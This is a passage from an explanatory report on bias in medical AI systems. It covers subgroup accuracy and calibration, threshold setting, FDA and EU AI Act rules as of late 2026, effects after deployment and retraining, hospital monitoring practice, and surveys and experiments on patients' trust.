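The model has no error to correct, but its sensitivity differs by 30 points because more people in group B are at high risk, so a gap in sensitivity alone does not show that a model is faulty. The direction of the gap can help show whether it is, because a well-calibrated model tends to have higher sensitivity in the group with more disease. In the invented hospital network, sensitivity was lower in the group where emergency stays were more common, which suggests a fault in the model.

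### Separate thresholds

A developer could equalise sensitivity in the last example by lowering the threshold for group A. The system would have to flag 600 of the 800 people in that group with a 10% risk to find 90% of its sick patients, which would find 60 more cases and add 540 false alarms. It would still flag nobody in group B with the same 10% risk, including 40 people who are ill, and that would be hard to justify to them.

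Separate thresholds make more sense when the same score corresponds to different true risks in different groups. Suppose a score of 12% corresponds to a true risk of 20% in group B, while scores in group A are accurate. A threshold of 20% for group A and 12% for group B then flags people at the same true risk. The developer could instead correct the scores for group B and use one threshold for everyone, which would also give doctors a number they could interpret.

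Either solution requires the system to have data on which group a patient belongs to, and the developer needs enough cases to set the threshold. If a subgroup has only 10 sick patients, a threshold that detects 80% of them sits just below the eighth-highest score among them, so one unusual patient could change it substantially.

### Screening, diagnosis and rationing

The right criterion depends on what happens after the AI flags a patient. In screening, which looks for disease in people who feel well, sensitivity in each group matters most, because a second test can usually identify false alarms but a missed patient may not return for years. A gap in sensitivity does not always call for separate thresholds, though. If a follow-up test is worthwhile for a person in group A with a 10% risk, it is normally worthwhile for a person in group B with the same risk. The programme should then lower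 the threshold for everyone, or look for measurements that better separate sick people from healthy ones in group A.

Calibration matters most in diagnosis, because the doctor has to decide what to do for an individual patient, and a stated risk of 30% should mean 30% whoever that patient is. If treatment is worthwhile above a certain risk, and its benefits and harms are the same in two groups of patients, using one threshold for both gives each patient the better choice. Raising the threshold for one group just to equalise error rates would deny useful treatment to some of its members.

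When a care programme has limited places, the main check is whether patients at the cutoff have equal needs in every group, as in the study of the cost-based risk score. A hospital can also compare the share of patients in need who get a place in each group. Equal false positive rates are a poor goal for such a programme because they depend partly on how many healthy people each group contains.

### What the rules require in late 2026

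The most detailed US advice on subgroup testing is still a draft, published by the FDA in January 2025. The FDA recommends that an AI device's labelling describe performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, test site and equipment, with confidence intervals. It also asks for the number of patients in the development data and their demographic mix. Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) quotes the draft's definition of bias, a tendency to produce incorrect results "in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way", which can affect all patients or only some.

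According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft also addresses the same-hospital problem by recommending testing on data from sites that did not supply training data. It further recommends planning the subgroup analysis in advance, which makes it harder for a company to publish only the comparisons that turn out well.

The guidance will not be legally binding even when final. Taylor reported that the FDA put it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, then moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to gather views on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices and monitor them after release.

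Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule applied the ban to tools that support decisions about patients, from AI systems to simple scoring charts. Hospitals and insurers had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A search for such inputs would find the old kidney equation. It might miss the cost-based risk score's effect on Black patients because that score did not use race, although the general ban would still apply.

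Since January 2025, US transparency rules for certified health-record software have required suppliers of predictive tools to give users information on 31 points, including who was in the training data and how the developer checked for fairness. The rules do not set a minimum standard of performance for any group. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation.

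The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to use training and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest.

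### Should subgroup results be compulsory?

One argument for requiring companies to report how well their products work for different groups is that voluntary reporting has failed. A company that knows its product works badly for one group has little reason to publish the figures, and hospitals can't choose a fairer product if no company publishes them. Walston and colleagues describe a cycle in which regulators lack the data they need to write rules, and without rules companies don't have to produce that data.

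Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of required testing. A company would first have to test its device on diverse stored data and report who the patients were. It would then have to run a study of at least 500 patients in normal clinical work and, after the device went on sale, a trial of at least 2,000 with subgroup analyses planned in advance. This would be a great improvement on current practice, but 2,000 patients may still be too few for the subgroup analyses. If 5% of them have a serious complication, a subgroup making up a tenth of the trial will have about 10 complications, or about five with the device and five without it if the trial compares the two.

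One objection to reporting results by subgroup is that small subgroups will produce misleading numbers. If a developer runs 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly fair system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A hospital might reject a good product as a result. Publishing the number of cases and the confidence interval would make this mistake less likely, and a developer should be able to report that a group was too small to support a conclusion.

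Cost is a more serious objection. Finding 62 cases in a small group may mean recruiting at many more hospitals, which a large manufacturer can afford more easily than a start-up. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Delay also harms patients in under-served groups if a new device would be better for them than the care they get now.

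Patients may refuse to state their race or income, and older records often lack this information. Walston and colleagues consider it impractical to require every study to collect data more thoroughly. They recommend that studies publish the information they have in a standard format and mark the rest as unknown.

Much of this disagreement is about the cost of recruiting patients, which is separate from the duty to publish results. A developer that has already recorded patients' sex and age can report results for each group at little expense. A rule should require each group's figures rather than only the gap between them, because a company could close the gap by making its device perform worse for the better-served group. Regulators could require developers to recruit more patients only when a missed case is dangerous and there is already reason to expect a gap, as with skin cancer detection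 on dark skin.

A shared test set could let companies split the cost of recruiting patients. Walston and colleagues suggest that researchers whose own records lack demographic details also test the product on a benchmark with enough patients in each group. If an independent laboratory held the data and ran the tests, companies would not each have to recruit the same hard-to-find patients, and they could not train their products on the test data.

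## What happens once a system is in use

Even a system that passes its tests before release helps a sick patient only if the clinic has it, it flags the illness, a clinician acts on the flag and the patient gets the recommended care. If these steps are independent, the share of sick patients who benefit is

P(clinic has the system) × sensitivity × P(clinician acts) × P(patient gets the care)

Suppose sensitivity is 80% in both groups, so a test of the system alone would show no difference between them. If the other three probabilities are each 90% in group A and 75% in group B, 58% of sick patients in group A benefit, compared with only 34% in group B.

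### New hospitals, new equipment and new patients

A system's accuracy can change when it moves to a new hospital, even if nobody alters the software. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that KATE, an emergency triage system, was right for 78.5% of adults and 67.1% of children. If those rates held everywhere, its accuracy would be about 77% in a hospital where a tenth of the patients were children and about 73% where half were.

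A more serious form of distribution shift occurs when the same input comes to mean something different. Suppose a system is used on 1,000 cases of a disease a year, 100 of them at rural clinics. The rural clinics buy a new scanner, and sensitivity there falls from 80% to 50%. Overall sensitivity falls only from 80% to 77%, which staff could easily mistake for chance.

The setting also affects accuracy. Tjiu and Lu found that AI for skin diagnosis was substantially less accurate in community clinics and on smartphone photographs. People who can't get to a dermatologist are probably the most likely to depend on such photographs.

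Local testing can also reveal faults that don't show up in an average. At the Texas clinics where Agovi and colleagues tested Epic's model for missed appointments, the model predicted the total number of absences almost exactly. But its calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.41, so it exaggerated the differences in risk between patients. With 23% of appointments missed overall, a prediction of 40% corresponded to a true risk of roughly 29%, and a prediction of 10% to roughly 17%. For patients who were not Hispanic, Black or White, the slope was 0.18 and the model ranked them by risk little better than guessing.

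### Doctors diagnosing skin disease with AI

Even a system that is equally accurate for two groups can help one of them more. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. The experiment used 364 photographs of 46 diseases, spread almost evenly across skin tones. Doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, then saw the AI's suggestion and could put it first, add it to their list or ignore it.

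The AI was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. Some doctors instead saw a version whose accuracy the researchers had raised to 84% by correcting some of its mistakes. Without the AI's help, participants were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The table shows how the ordinary AI affected diagnosis of the eight main diseases.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care doctors |
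|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, without AI | 27% | 13% |
| First diagnosis correct, with AI | 36% | 22% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, without AI | 37% | 17% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, with AI | 60% | 47% |
| Change in the gap between light and dark skin | No significant change | 5 points wider |

The AI also improved primary care doctors' accuracy on dark skin, but by about 5 percentage points less than on light skin. Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI's advice prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that primary care doctors know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Primary care doctors who treated mostly White patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin before seeing any AI advice.

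When the AI was wrong, doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with its suggestion less than 2% of the time. However, they had only one photograph per case, no medical history and no real patient to worry about. They also learned the right answer after each image, which doesn't happen in a clinic.

The screen layout also affected the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses. When the button for making the AI's suggestion the first diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, accuracy was 12 points lower among dermatologists and 7 points lower among primary care doctors.

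### How the wording of biased advice changes decisions

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether wording can limit the damage from a biased system. The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight invented calls to a crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and varied the man's race and religion at random. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if the man might turn violent.

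Some participants had no AI advice. Others saw advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag for a risk of violence. Other groups saw the same two kinds of advice from an unbiased model.

The table shows clinicians' odds of calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 1 means no difference.

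| Advice | Black men compared with White men | Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

If clinicians called the police for 40% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 51% of Black men. The other participants were just as susceptible as the clinicians.

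The intervals in the table are too wide to prove that flags are safer, but a second result is clearer. A recommendation from the biased model to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag from the same model had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). The unbiased model's flags also had less effect than its recommendations, multiplying the odds by 1.57 rather than 2.74. Using flags therefore gives a hospital some protection from a biased system but reduces the benefit of an unbiased one.

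The clinicians showed no bias without AI, perhaps because the descriptions stated race openly and put them on their guard. The result might have been different if race had only been suggested by a name or an accent.

Clinicians may also treat the same advice differently depending on the patient. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* warns that doctors' implicit biases could lead them to accept recommendations for some groups and override them for others. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI in real primary care, none of which reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

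### A trial with wound photographs

A recent British trial did compare results by skin tone. In *AI-enabled digital wound monitoring after cardiac surgery*, Rochon, Tanner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 120 heart bypass patients to usual care with or without AI monitoring. For three weeks, the 62 patients in the AI group received weekly requests for photographs of their wounds. The AI flagged images that might show a problem, and staff reviewed every image.

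Staff agreed with the AI on 84% of images of light skin (200 of 239) and 95% of images of darker skin (105 of 110). This is encouraging, but the darker group had only 22 patients and included everyone outside the lightest of six skin-tone categories. Only two patients in the AI group were Black. Of the 44 disagreements, 39 were unnecessary flags and five were missed problems. The percentages count both kinds of mistake together, so they are a poor measure of sensitivity on darker skin.

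The trial offered phones and internet access to patients who needed them, but 59% of those surveyed still needed help taking the photographs and 66% needed help sending them. The system may therefore be harder to use for patients who have nobody to help them, and only four people in the AI group lived alone.

### Who gets the tool and the follow-up care

Hospitals with less money are less likely to use any AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, of which 81% used some form of AI. After adjustment for other characteristics, independent hospitals were 13 percentage points less likely to use it than members of hospital groups. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 points less likely to use it than other hospitals.

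Cost is one reason a clinic may go without an AI tool. Changaris and Niameh (2026) point out in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* that US insurers have no billing codes for most AI outputs, so hospitals must pay for installation and monitoring themselves. That is easier for a wealthy hospital group than for a rural clinic. Going without a tool is only a disadvantage if the tool works, though, and a clinic that can't afford to monitor a system may be better off without it.

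Patients also differ in whether they get the care a system recommends. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* cites a study in which non-White patients were less likely than White patients to complete the recommended follow-up after a scan unexpectedly showed a lump in the lung. Software that found more of these lumps could therefore help White patients more, even if it were equally accurate for everyone.

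### Systems that narrowed a gap in care

*Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a review of evidence since the pandemic, finds no support for broad claims that AI has already made healthcare much more equal. But AI has helped in some places where patients had trouble getting a test or an appointment.

The best evidence comes from diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness but often has no early symptoms. People with diabetes should have their eyes checked every year, but many skip the check because it requires a separate trip to a specialist. LumineticsCore, an AI system, analyses photographs of the retina during an ordinary clinic visit and gives a result without a specialist.

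Huang, Channa and colleagues studied more than 17,000 patients at Johns Hopkins Medicine in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (2024). Some clinics introduced the AI system between 2019 and 2021, while others continued to refer patients elsewhere. The table shows the share of patients who had their yearly eye check.

| Patients | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
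|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Asian | 61.1% | 60.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| On Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Commercial or other insurance | 43.1% | 52.5% | 35.5% | 37.0% |
| Preferred language not English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than at the others (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1). Huang and colleagues emphasise that the gap between Asian and Black patients at the AI clinics shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5, but that comparison includes only about 200 Asian patients a year. Black and White patients already had nearly equal rates in 2019. The result for Medicaid patients is more persuasive, because they started well behind patients with commercial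 insurance and the gap narrowed from 13 points to 9. Patients who preferred a language other than English gained little, although they were too few for a precise estimate.

The clinics did not adopt the system at random, and the pandemic disrupted care during the study. The study counted eye checks but did not measure whether patients got treatment or kept their sight. Michael Abramoff, a co-author, founded the company that makes the system.

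A randomised trial in young people with diabetes gives better evidence of cause and effect. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports that offering the AI check on the spot led more patients in a racially diverse group to complete an eye exam. Patients whose check found disease were also more likely to see an eye specialist afterwards.

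The camera's cost could still keep poorer clinics from using such systems. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version for a cheaper handheld camera. A trial with 626 participants found no bias by race, ethnicity or sex. But only about 108 participants were Black, and perhaps 31 of them had the disease, which is too few to rule out a 10-point gap in sensitivity.

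A public hospital in San Francisco used AI as part of a programme for heart failure, for which Black patients had been readmitted more often than others. According to UCSF's *DOM Newsletter February 2025* (2025), the programme cut 30-day readmissions by 13% and deaths within a year by 6%, and eliminated the gap for Black patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *San Francisco hospital receives health equity award from Kaiser, Joint Commission* reports only that the readmission gap had shrunk by 5.4% since 2022.

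The AI probably does not account for all of the improvement. Zier, who helped lead the work, and his colleagues did not expect a risk score alone to be enough, so they combined it with advice to doctors on what to do next. The hospital also opened a clinic for patients' social and behavioural needs. It had a strong reason to keep the programme going, because it had been losing $1.2 million a year for missing a readmission target.

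AI can also make it easier to ask for help. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* cites a study by Habicht and colleagues of a chatbot that people in England can use to refer themselves for talking therapy. Referrals rose overall, and especially among minority groups such as bisexual and non-binary people. Some people in these groups valued not having to face a person's judgement. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* discloses that some of the researchers studying the chatbot also developed and sell it. More referrals help only if the service has enough therapists.

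### How retraining can widen a gap

Hospitals and developers retrain models to keep them up to date, but the new data may depend on what the old model did. Suppose groups A and B each have 400 patients a year with warning signs of a disease, and 80 in each group have it. The hospital can afford 500 tests a year and gives them to the patients with the highest scores from the model. Because older records contain fewer diagnoses from group B, the first model selects 300 patients from A and 200 from B.

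The test is always right, and one in five of the selected patients in each group has the disease. Everyone else goes untested and is recorded as healthy. This is called the problem of selective labels. At the end of each year, the team retrains the model on that year's records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease each year | 80 | 80 |
| Tested in round 1 | 300 | 200 |
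| Cases found in round 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Risk the model learns from round 1 | 15% (60 of 400) | 10% (40 of 400) |
| Tested in round 2 | 400 | 100 |
| Cases found in round 2 | 80 | 20 |
| Risk the model learns from round 2 | 20% (80 of 400) | 5% (20 of 400) |

After round 1, the model estimates the risk for patients with warning signs at 15% in group A and 10% in group B. In round 2, all 400 patients from group A are therefore tested first, which leaves 100 tests for group B. Missed cases rise from 40 to 60 in group B and fall from 20 to zero in group A.

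The hospital's totals would not reveal the problem, because the hospital finds 100 cases in each round and one test in five is positive. After round 2, the model's predictions match the records exactly in both groups. The warning sign is that 20% of tested patients in group B have the disease, although the model now predicts 5%.

Retraining only on tested patients would fix the problem in this example, because the model would learn a risk of 20% for both groups. In a real hospital, tested patients may be sicker than untested patients, so the team might also need to test some patients at random.

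Preventive care can make patients' underlying risk look lower in the data. Suppose a patient has a 40% risk of an emergency hospital stay, and weekly calls from a nurse reduce it to 20%. A model retrained on such patients estimates their risk at 20% and may then drop them from the programme that lowered it. To avoid this, the team has to record who received the calls and estimate each patient's risk without the calls.

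### What a hospital can monitor

A hospital can start by running the system on its own past records. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how a team at the University of California, Davis, checked a model that identifies patients who might need help from a care manager. The team compared predicted and actual emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays over a year, by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood.

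Once the system is in use, the hospital should repeat the comparison, since patients and equipment change. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* recommends tracking calibration, new devices, changes in the patient population, overrides and results by subgroup.

If nurses override 40% of the system's flags for patients in group B and 10% in group A, they may be dismissing group B's symptoms, or the system may be raising more false alarms for that group. The hospital can find out which by checking what happened to the patients whose flags the nurses overrode. If many of those in group B turned out to be ill, the nurses were probably too quick to reject the flags.

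The hospital should also decide in advance when to switch the system off. Suppose the system normally finds 80% of cases, and the hospital will suspend it if it finds 12 or fewer of 20 cases in any subgroup. If sensitivity in a subgroup is still 80%, a set of 20 cases has a 3% chance of triggering the rule. If sensitivity has dropped to 50%, the chance is 87%. But a subgroup with 10 cases a year would take two years to reach 20, so small hospitals may need to pool their results. The hospital must also find out about cases the system missed, and staff must still be able to work without the system.

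### What hospitals do

Most US hospitals report some monitoring of predictive AI. ONC, the US government's health technology office, analysed a 2024 survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of these, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Only 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias, up from 44% in 2023. Another 21% did not know whether anyone had checked for bias.

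*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used a slightly different set of hospitals from the same survey and put that last figure at 53%. It also found that 53% monitored most or all of their models after launch. Hospitals reported their own practices, so a "check for bias" could mean anything from a quick look at one model's average results to a full analysis by subgroup.

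Larger hospitals, urban hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to check their models for accuracy and bias, according to ONC. Patients at small independent hospitals are therefore less likely to have access to AI, and less likely to have someone checking it if their hospital does use it.

Generative AI is spreading faster than these checks. The share of hospitals using it in their electronic records rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Everson and colleagues looked at hospitals that had not checked most of their predictive models for accuracy or bias and did not monitor most of them after launch. In 2024, 28% of those hospitals were already using generative AI.

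## How biased systems affect patients' trust

Trust is a patient's willingness to rely on an AI system or a hospital. Patients who lack that trust can refuse the system or avoid a hospital that uses one. Whether this harms them depends on whether the system or hospital is trustworthy, meaning that relying on it would be justified.

Suppose a skin app finds 90% of cancers on light skin but only 60% on dark skin, while local doctors find 80% on both. An advertising campaign then raises the share of patients who use the app instead of a doctor from 30% to 80%. The share of cancers found rises from 83% to 88% on light skin but falls from 74% to 64% on dark skin. The dark-skinned patients who distrusted the app were right to do so. If the app had been better than the doctors for everyone, the same distrust would have led to avoidable deaths.

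### What surveys have found

*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) surveyed 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023 about whether they trusted their health care system to use AI responsibly and to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. On a four-point scale from "not true" to "very true", 65.8% reported low trust in responsible use and 57.7% in protection from harm.

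The table compares the odds of trusting between groups, with 95% confidence intervals. A value below 1 means the first group was less trusting.

| Comparison | Trust in responsible use | Trust in protection from harm |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced discrimination in care, compared with not | 0.66 (0.48–0.92) | 0.57 (0.40–0.81) |
| Women, compared with men | 0.77 (0.62–0.96) | 0.95 (0.75–1.20) |
| Income above $75,000, compared with lower | 0.71 (0.54–0.94) | 0.92 (0.67–1.26) |
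| Black, compared with White | 1.25 (0.91–1.74) | 1.37 (1.02–1.83) |
| Hispanic, compared with White | 1.28 (0.94–1.76) | 1.24 (0.90–1.73) |
| Asian, compared with White | 2.64 (1.46–4.78) | 1.46 (0.74–2.88) |

People who had experienced discrimination had lower odds of trusting their health system to use AI responsibly (odds ratio 0.66). If 34% of people who had not experienced discrimination trusted it to do so, about 25% of those who had experienced discrimination would. General trust in the health system mattered more, multiplying the odds by about four, while knowledge of AI made no clear difference.

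The results by race are adjusted to compare people with the same general trust in the health system and the same experience of discrimination. If Black patients experience more discrimination, and this makes them less trusting, the adjustment removes part of the racial difference in trust. Another limitation is that the Asian group had only 53 people.

Many people use AI for health advice because they lack an alternative. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had asked AI for mental health advice, compared with 12% of White adults. Uninsured people were also more likely to have done so than insured people (30% versus 14%). Among users with incomes below $40,000, 32% said a major reason for turning to AI was that they couldn't afford a provider.

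Outside the US, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. About 58% had a positive view of AI in healthcare, and women were less trusting than men. Most (73%) wanted doctors and AI to make diagnoses together, with the doctor deciding. Hospitals handed out the questionnaires or displayed them in places such as waiting rooms, so the survey could not reach people who distrust hospitals enough to stay away.

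People can trust their doctors and still worry about AI. In a Singapore survey, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, 95% of respondents had some or a lot of trust in physicians, but 51% had some or a lot of fear that AI would cause unintentional harm.

### Patients who expect AI to be fairer

Some people hope AI will treat them better than doctors have. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* reports that in a December 2022 survey, 51% of Americans who saw racial bias in medicine as a problem thought relying more on AI would improve matters. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a 2026 review of interview studies, describes minority patients who saw AI as a "safe space" where they could raise sensitive subjects without shame and avoid staff they considered biased.

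Patients can be both hopeful and worried about AI. *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* reports a survey of 500 people in which 61% of Black participants expected AI to improve mental healthcare, compared with 47% of White participants. But Black participants were also more likely to be very concerned about a wrong diagnosis. The survey included only 66 Black people, so these percentages are imprecise.

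A patient can reasonably prefer AI to a biased doctor even if the AI is also biased. If a doctor misses 40% of cases in the patient's group and an AI system misses 30%, the patient is right to choose the AI, even if it misses only 10% of cases in everyone else.

### What happens when people learn about bias

Researchers can test whether bias causes distrust by randomly varying what people learn about a system. They cannot determine this from surveys, because people who have experienced discrimination may differ from others in many other ways.

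In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two clinic visits six times. The table shows how each feature of a visit changed the probability that people would choose it.

| Feature of the visit | Change in percentage points |
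|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| Clinician present | +18.4 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population, instead of no information | +11.9 |
| AI approved by the FDA | +11.1 |
| AI certified by the local hospital | +7.8 |
| AI trained on disproportionately White, male and wealthy people, instead of no information | No clear change |

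The last result is surprising. People may have assumed the worst when they had no information, or they may not have expected skewed data to affect their own diagnosis. About 62% of respondents were White, so the average could also hide a stronger reaction among Black respondents.

A system can have FDA approval and outperform specialists on average, yet still work badly for some groups. A hospital could therefore advertise both facts truthfully and persuade patients in those groups to rely on it.

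In an earlier experiment, assuring people that an AI was designed to avoid racial bias did little to make them choose it. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 US adults to choose between a human specialist and an AI clinic. Telling some of them that developers had carefully designed and tested the AI to avoid racial bias multiplied the odds of choosing AI by 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.92 to 1.31, so it may have had no effect. The estimate for Black respondents alone was 1.17, but it was even less certain. Learning that the AI was more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds by 1.48, and learning that a trained counsellor would listen to the patient did so by 1.27.

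Black respondents were less likely than White respondents to choose AI (odds ratio 0.73), and Native American respondents were more likely to (1.37). But the difference between Black and White respondents was clear only after the researchers adjusted for trust in doctors, hospitals and AI companies. When they adjusted only for demographics, the odds ratio was 0.84, a difference that could be due to chance.

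These experiments tested a claim of fairness and a description of the data, but did not give people a system's error rate for their own group. A non-medical experiment, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), told people that a model was biased. This generally had no effect on trust when the model used a protected characteristic directly. When the bias came through a proxy, trust often changed if people also learned how the proxy related to the characteristic and saw explanations of the model's decisions.

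### Tests on people like the patient

The clearest evidence that representation affects trust comes from research on drugs. Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues (2022), in *Representation and Extrapolation*, described a new blood pressure drug to 275 Black and White patients with high blood pressure. They varied the share of Black participants in the drug's trial but kept the drug's effectiveness the same. Black patients who read about a representative trial were 20 percentage points more likely to say the drug would work as well for them as it had in the trial. White patients' answers did not change significantly.

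It is hard to say whether this caution is justified. About 80% of 290 new drug approvals lacked separate results for Black patients. Where such results existed, 91% showed no difference in benefit. Caution is easier to justify for medical AI, because researchers have repeatedly measured lower accuracy in under-represented groups, for example in skin diagnosis.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether patients would be more willing to use an AI system built by a diverse team. The closest evidence is from clinical research. *Investigator Racial Diversity and Clinical Trial Participation* (Alsan, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) found that Black respondents were 12.6% more interested in joining a study led by a Black researcher. Having a lead researcher of the same sex made no difference. Patients rarely know who developed an AI system, so the effect may not carry over to AI.

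### No measured fall in trust after a real failure

No published study appears to link the failure of a real medical AI system, such as the cost-based risk score, to a measured fall in patients' trust, perhaps partly because patients seldom find out about such failures. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, only 16% said that a provider had used AI in their care, while 46% were not sure.

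Writers on the subject often assume that biased systems affect patients' trust. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* argues that AI could damage trust and points to a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealthcare used a faulty tool to deny care to elderly patients. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) says that biased systems affect public trust, but its evidence comes from interviews with nine AI practitioners, not patients. To measure the effect, researchers could survey patients before and after their hospital disclosed a failure, and compare them with patients at a similar hospital that had none.

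### Does distrust lead to missing data?

Many researchers describe a loop in which unfair treatment makes patients distrustful, so they stay out of research. Developers then have too little data on them, so the resulting systems work poorly for them and their distrust grows. *A Conference (Missingness in Action) to Address Missingness in Data and AI* states that past exploitation has made some communities reluctant to take part in research.

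Reasonable evidence suggests that unfair treatment is associated with distrust. Nong and Platt found this association for trust in AI. *Cancer clinical trial participation* describes focus groups with 99 Black participants, in which people raised racism and distrust of health systems when discussing cancer trials.

The evidence that distrust keeps people out of research is weaker. *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?* reviewed 20 studies covering more than 70,000 people's decisions about whether to take part. In the three studies that involved only interviews or other research without treatment, 82.2% of African Americans agreed to take part, compared with 83.5% of White people and 86.1% of Hispanic people. Critics replied that mistrust of healthcare is common among African Americans. Wendler and Emanuel answered in their *Authors' Reply* (2006)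 that they had measured what people do when researchers invite them, not how they feel about it.

Access and invitations can matter far more than consent. The next table uses the consent rates from the review, but the other numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attend a hospital that runs the study | 400 | 200 |
| Receive an invitation | 200 | 60 |
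| Agree to take part | 167 | 49 |

Raising group B's consent rate to match group A's would add one participant, while giving group B the same access and as many invitations as group A would add 115.

Data from real trials fit this explanation. According to *Representativeness of Black Patients in Cancer Clinical Trials*, Black people made up 12.1% of US cancer patients and 9.0% of participants in trials run by SWOG, a publicly funded research network, but only 2.9% of participants in trials sponsored by drug companies. Some patients may distrust companies more, but a threefold difference suggests that where a trial recruits and whom its staff approach matter a great deal. In *There's not enough studies*, an interview study of Black cancer patients, 12 of the 17 who had been invited to take part in research accepted. Several wanted to take part because they knew that data on Black patients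 were lacking, which is the opposite of what the loop predicts.

The review does not rule out a role for distrust, because it counted only people whom researchers had invited, which excludes those who avoid hospitals. Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues also cite a survey in which Black respondents said they would be less likely than White respondents to join a trial if asked.

This earlier effect of distrust may matter more for medical AI. Developers often train systems on existing hospital records, which include patients who never volunteered for research. Distrust can still leave gaps in those records if people delay care or withhold information. A participant in a British interview study, *Exploring Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, said that people in South Asian and Black communities often do not talk about their health, so "AI will only know about white communities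 who talk about these conditions".

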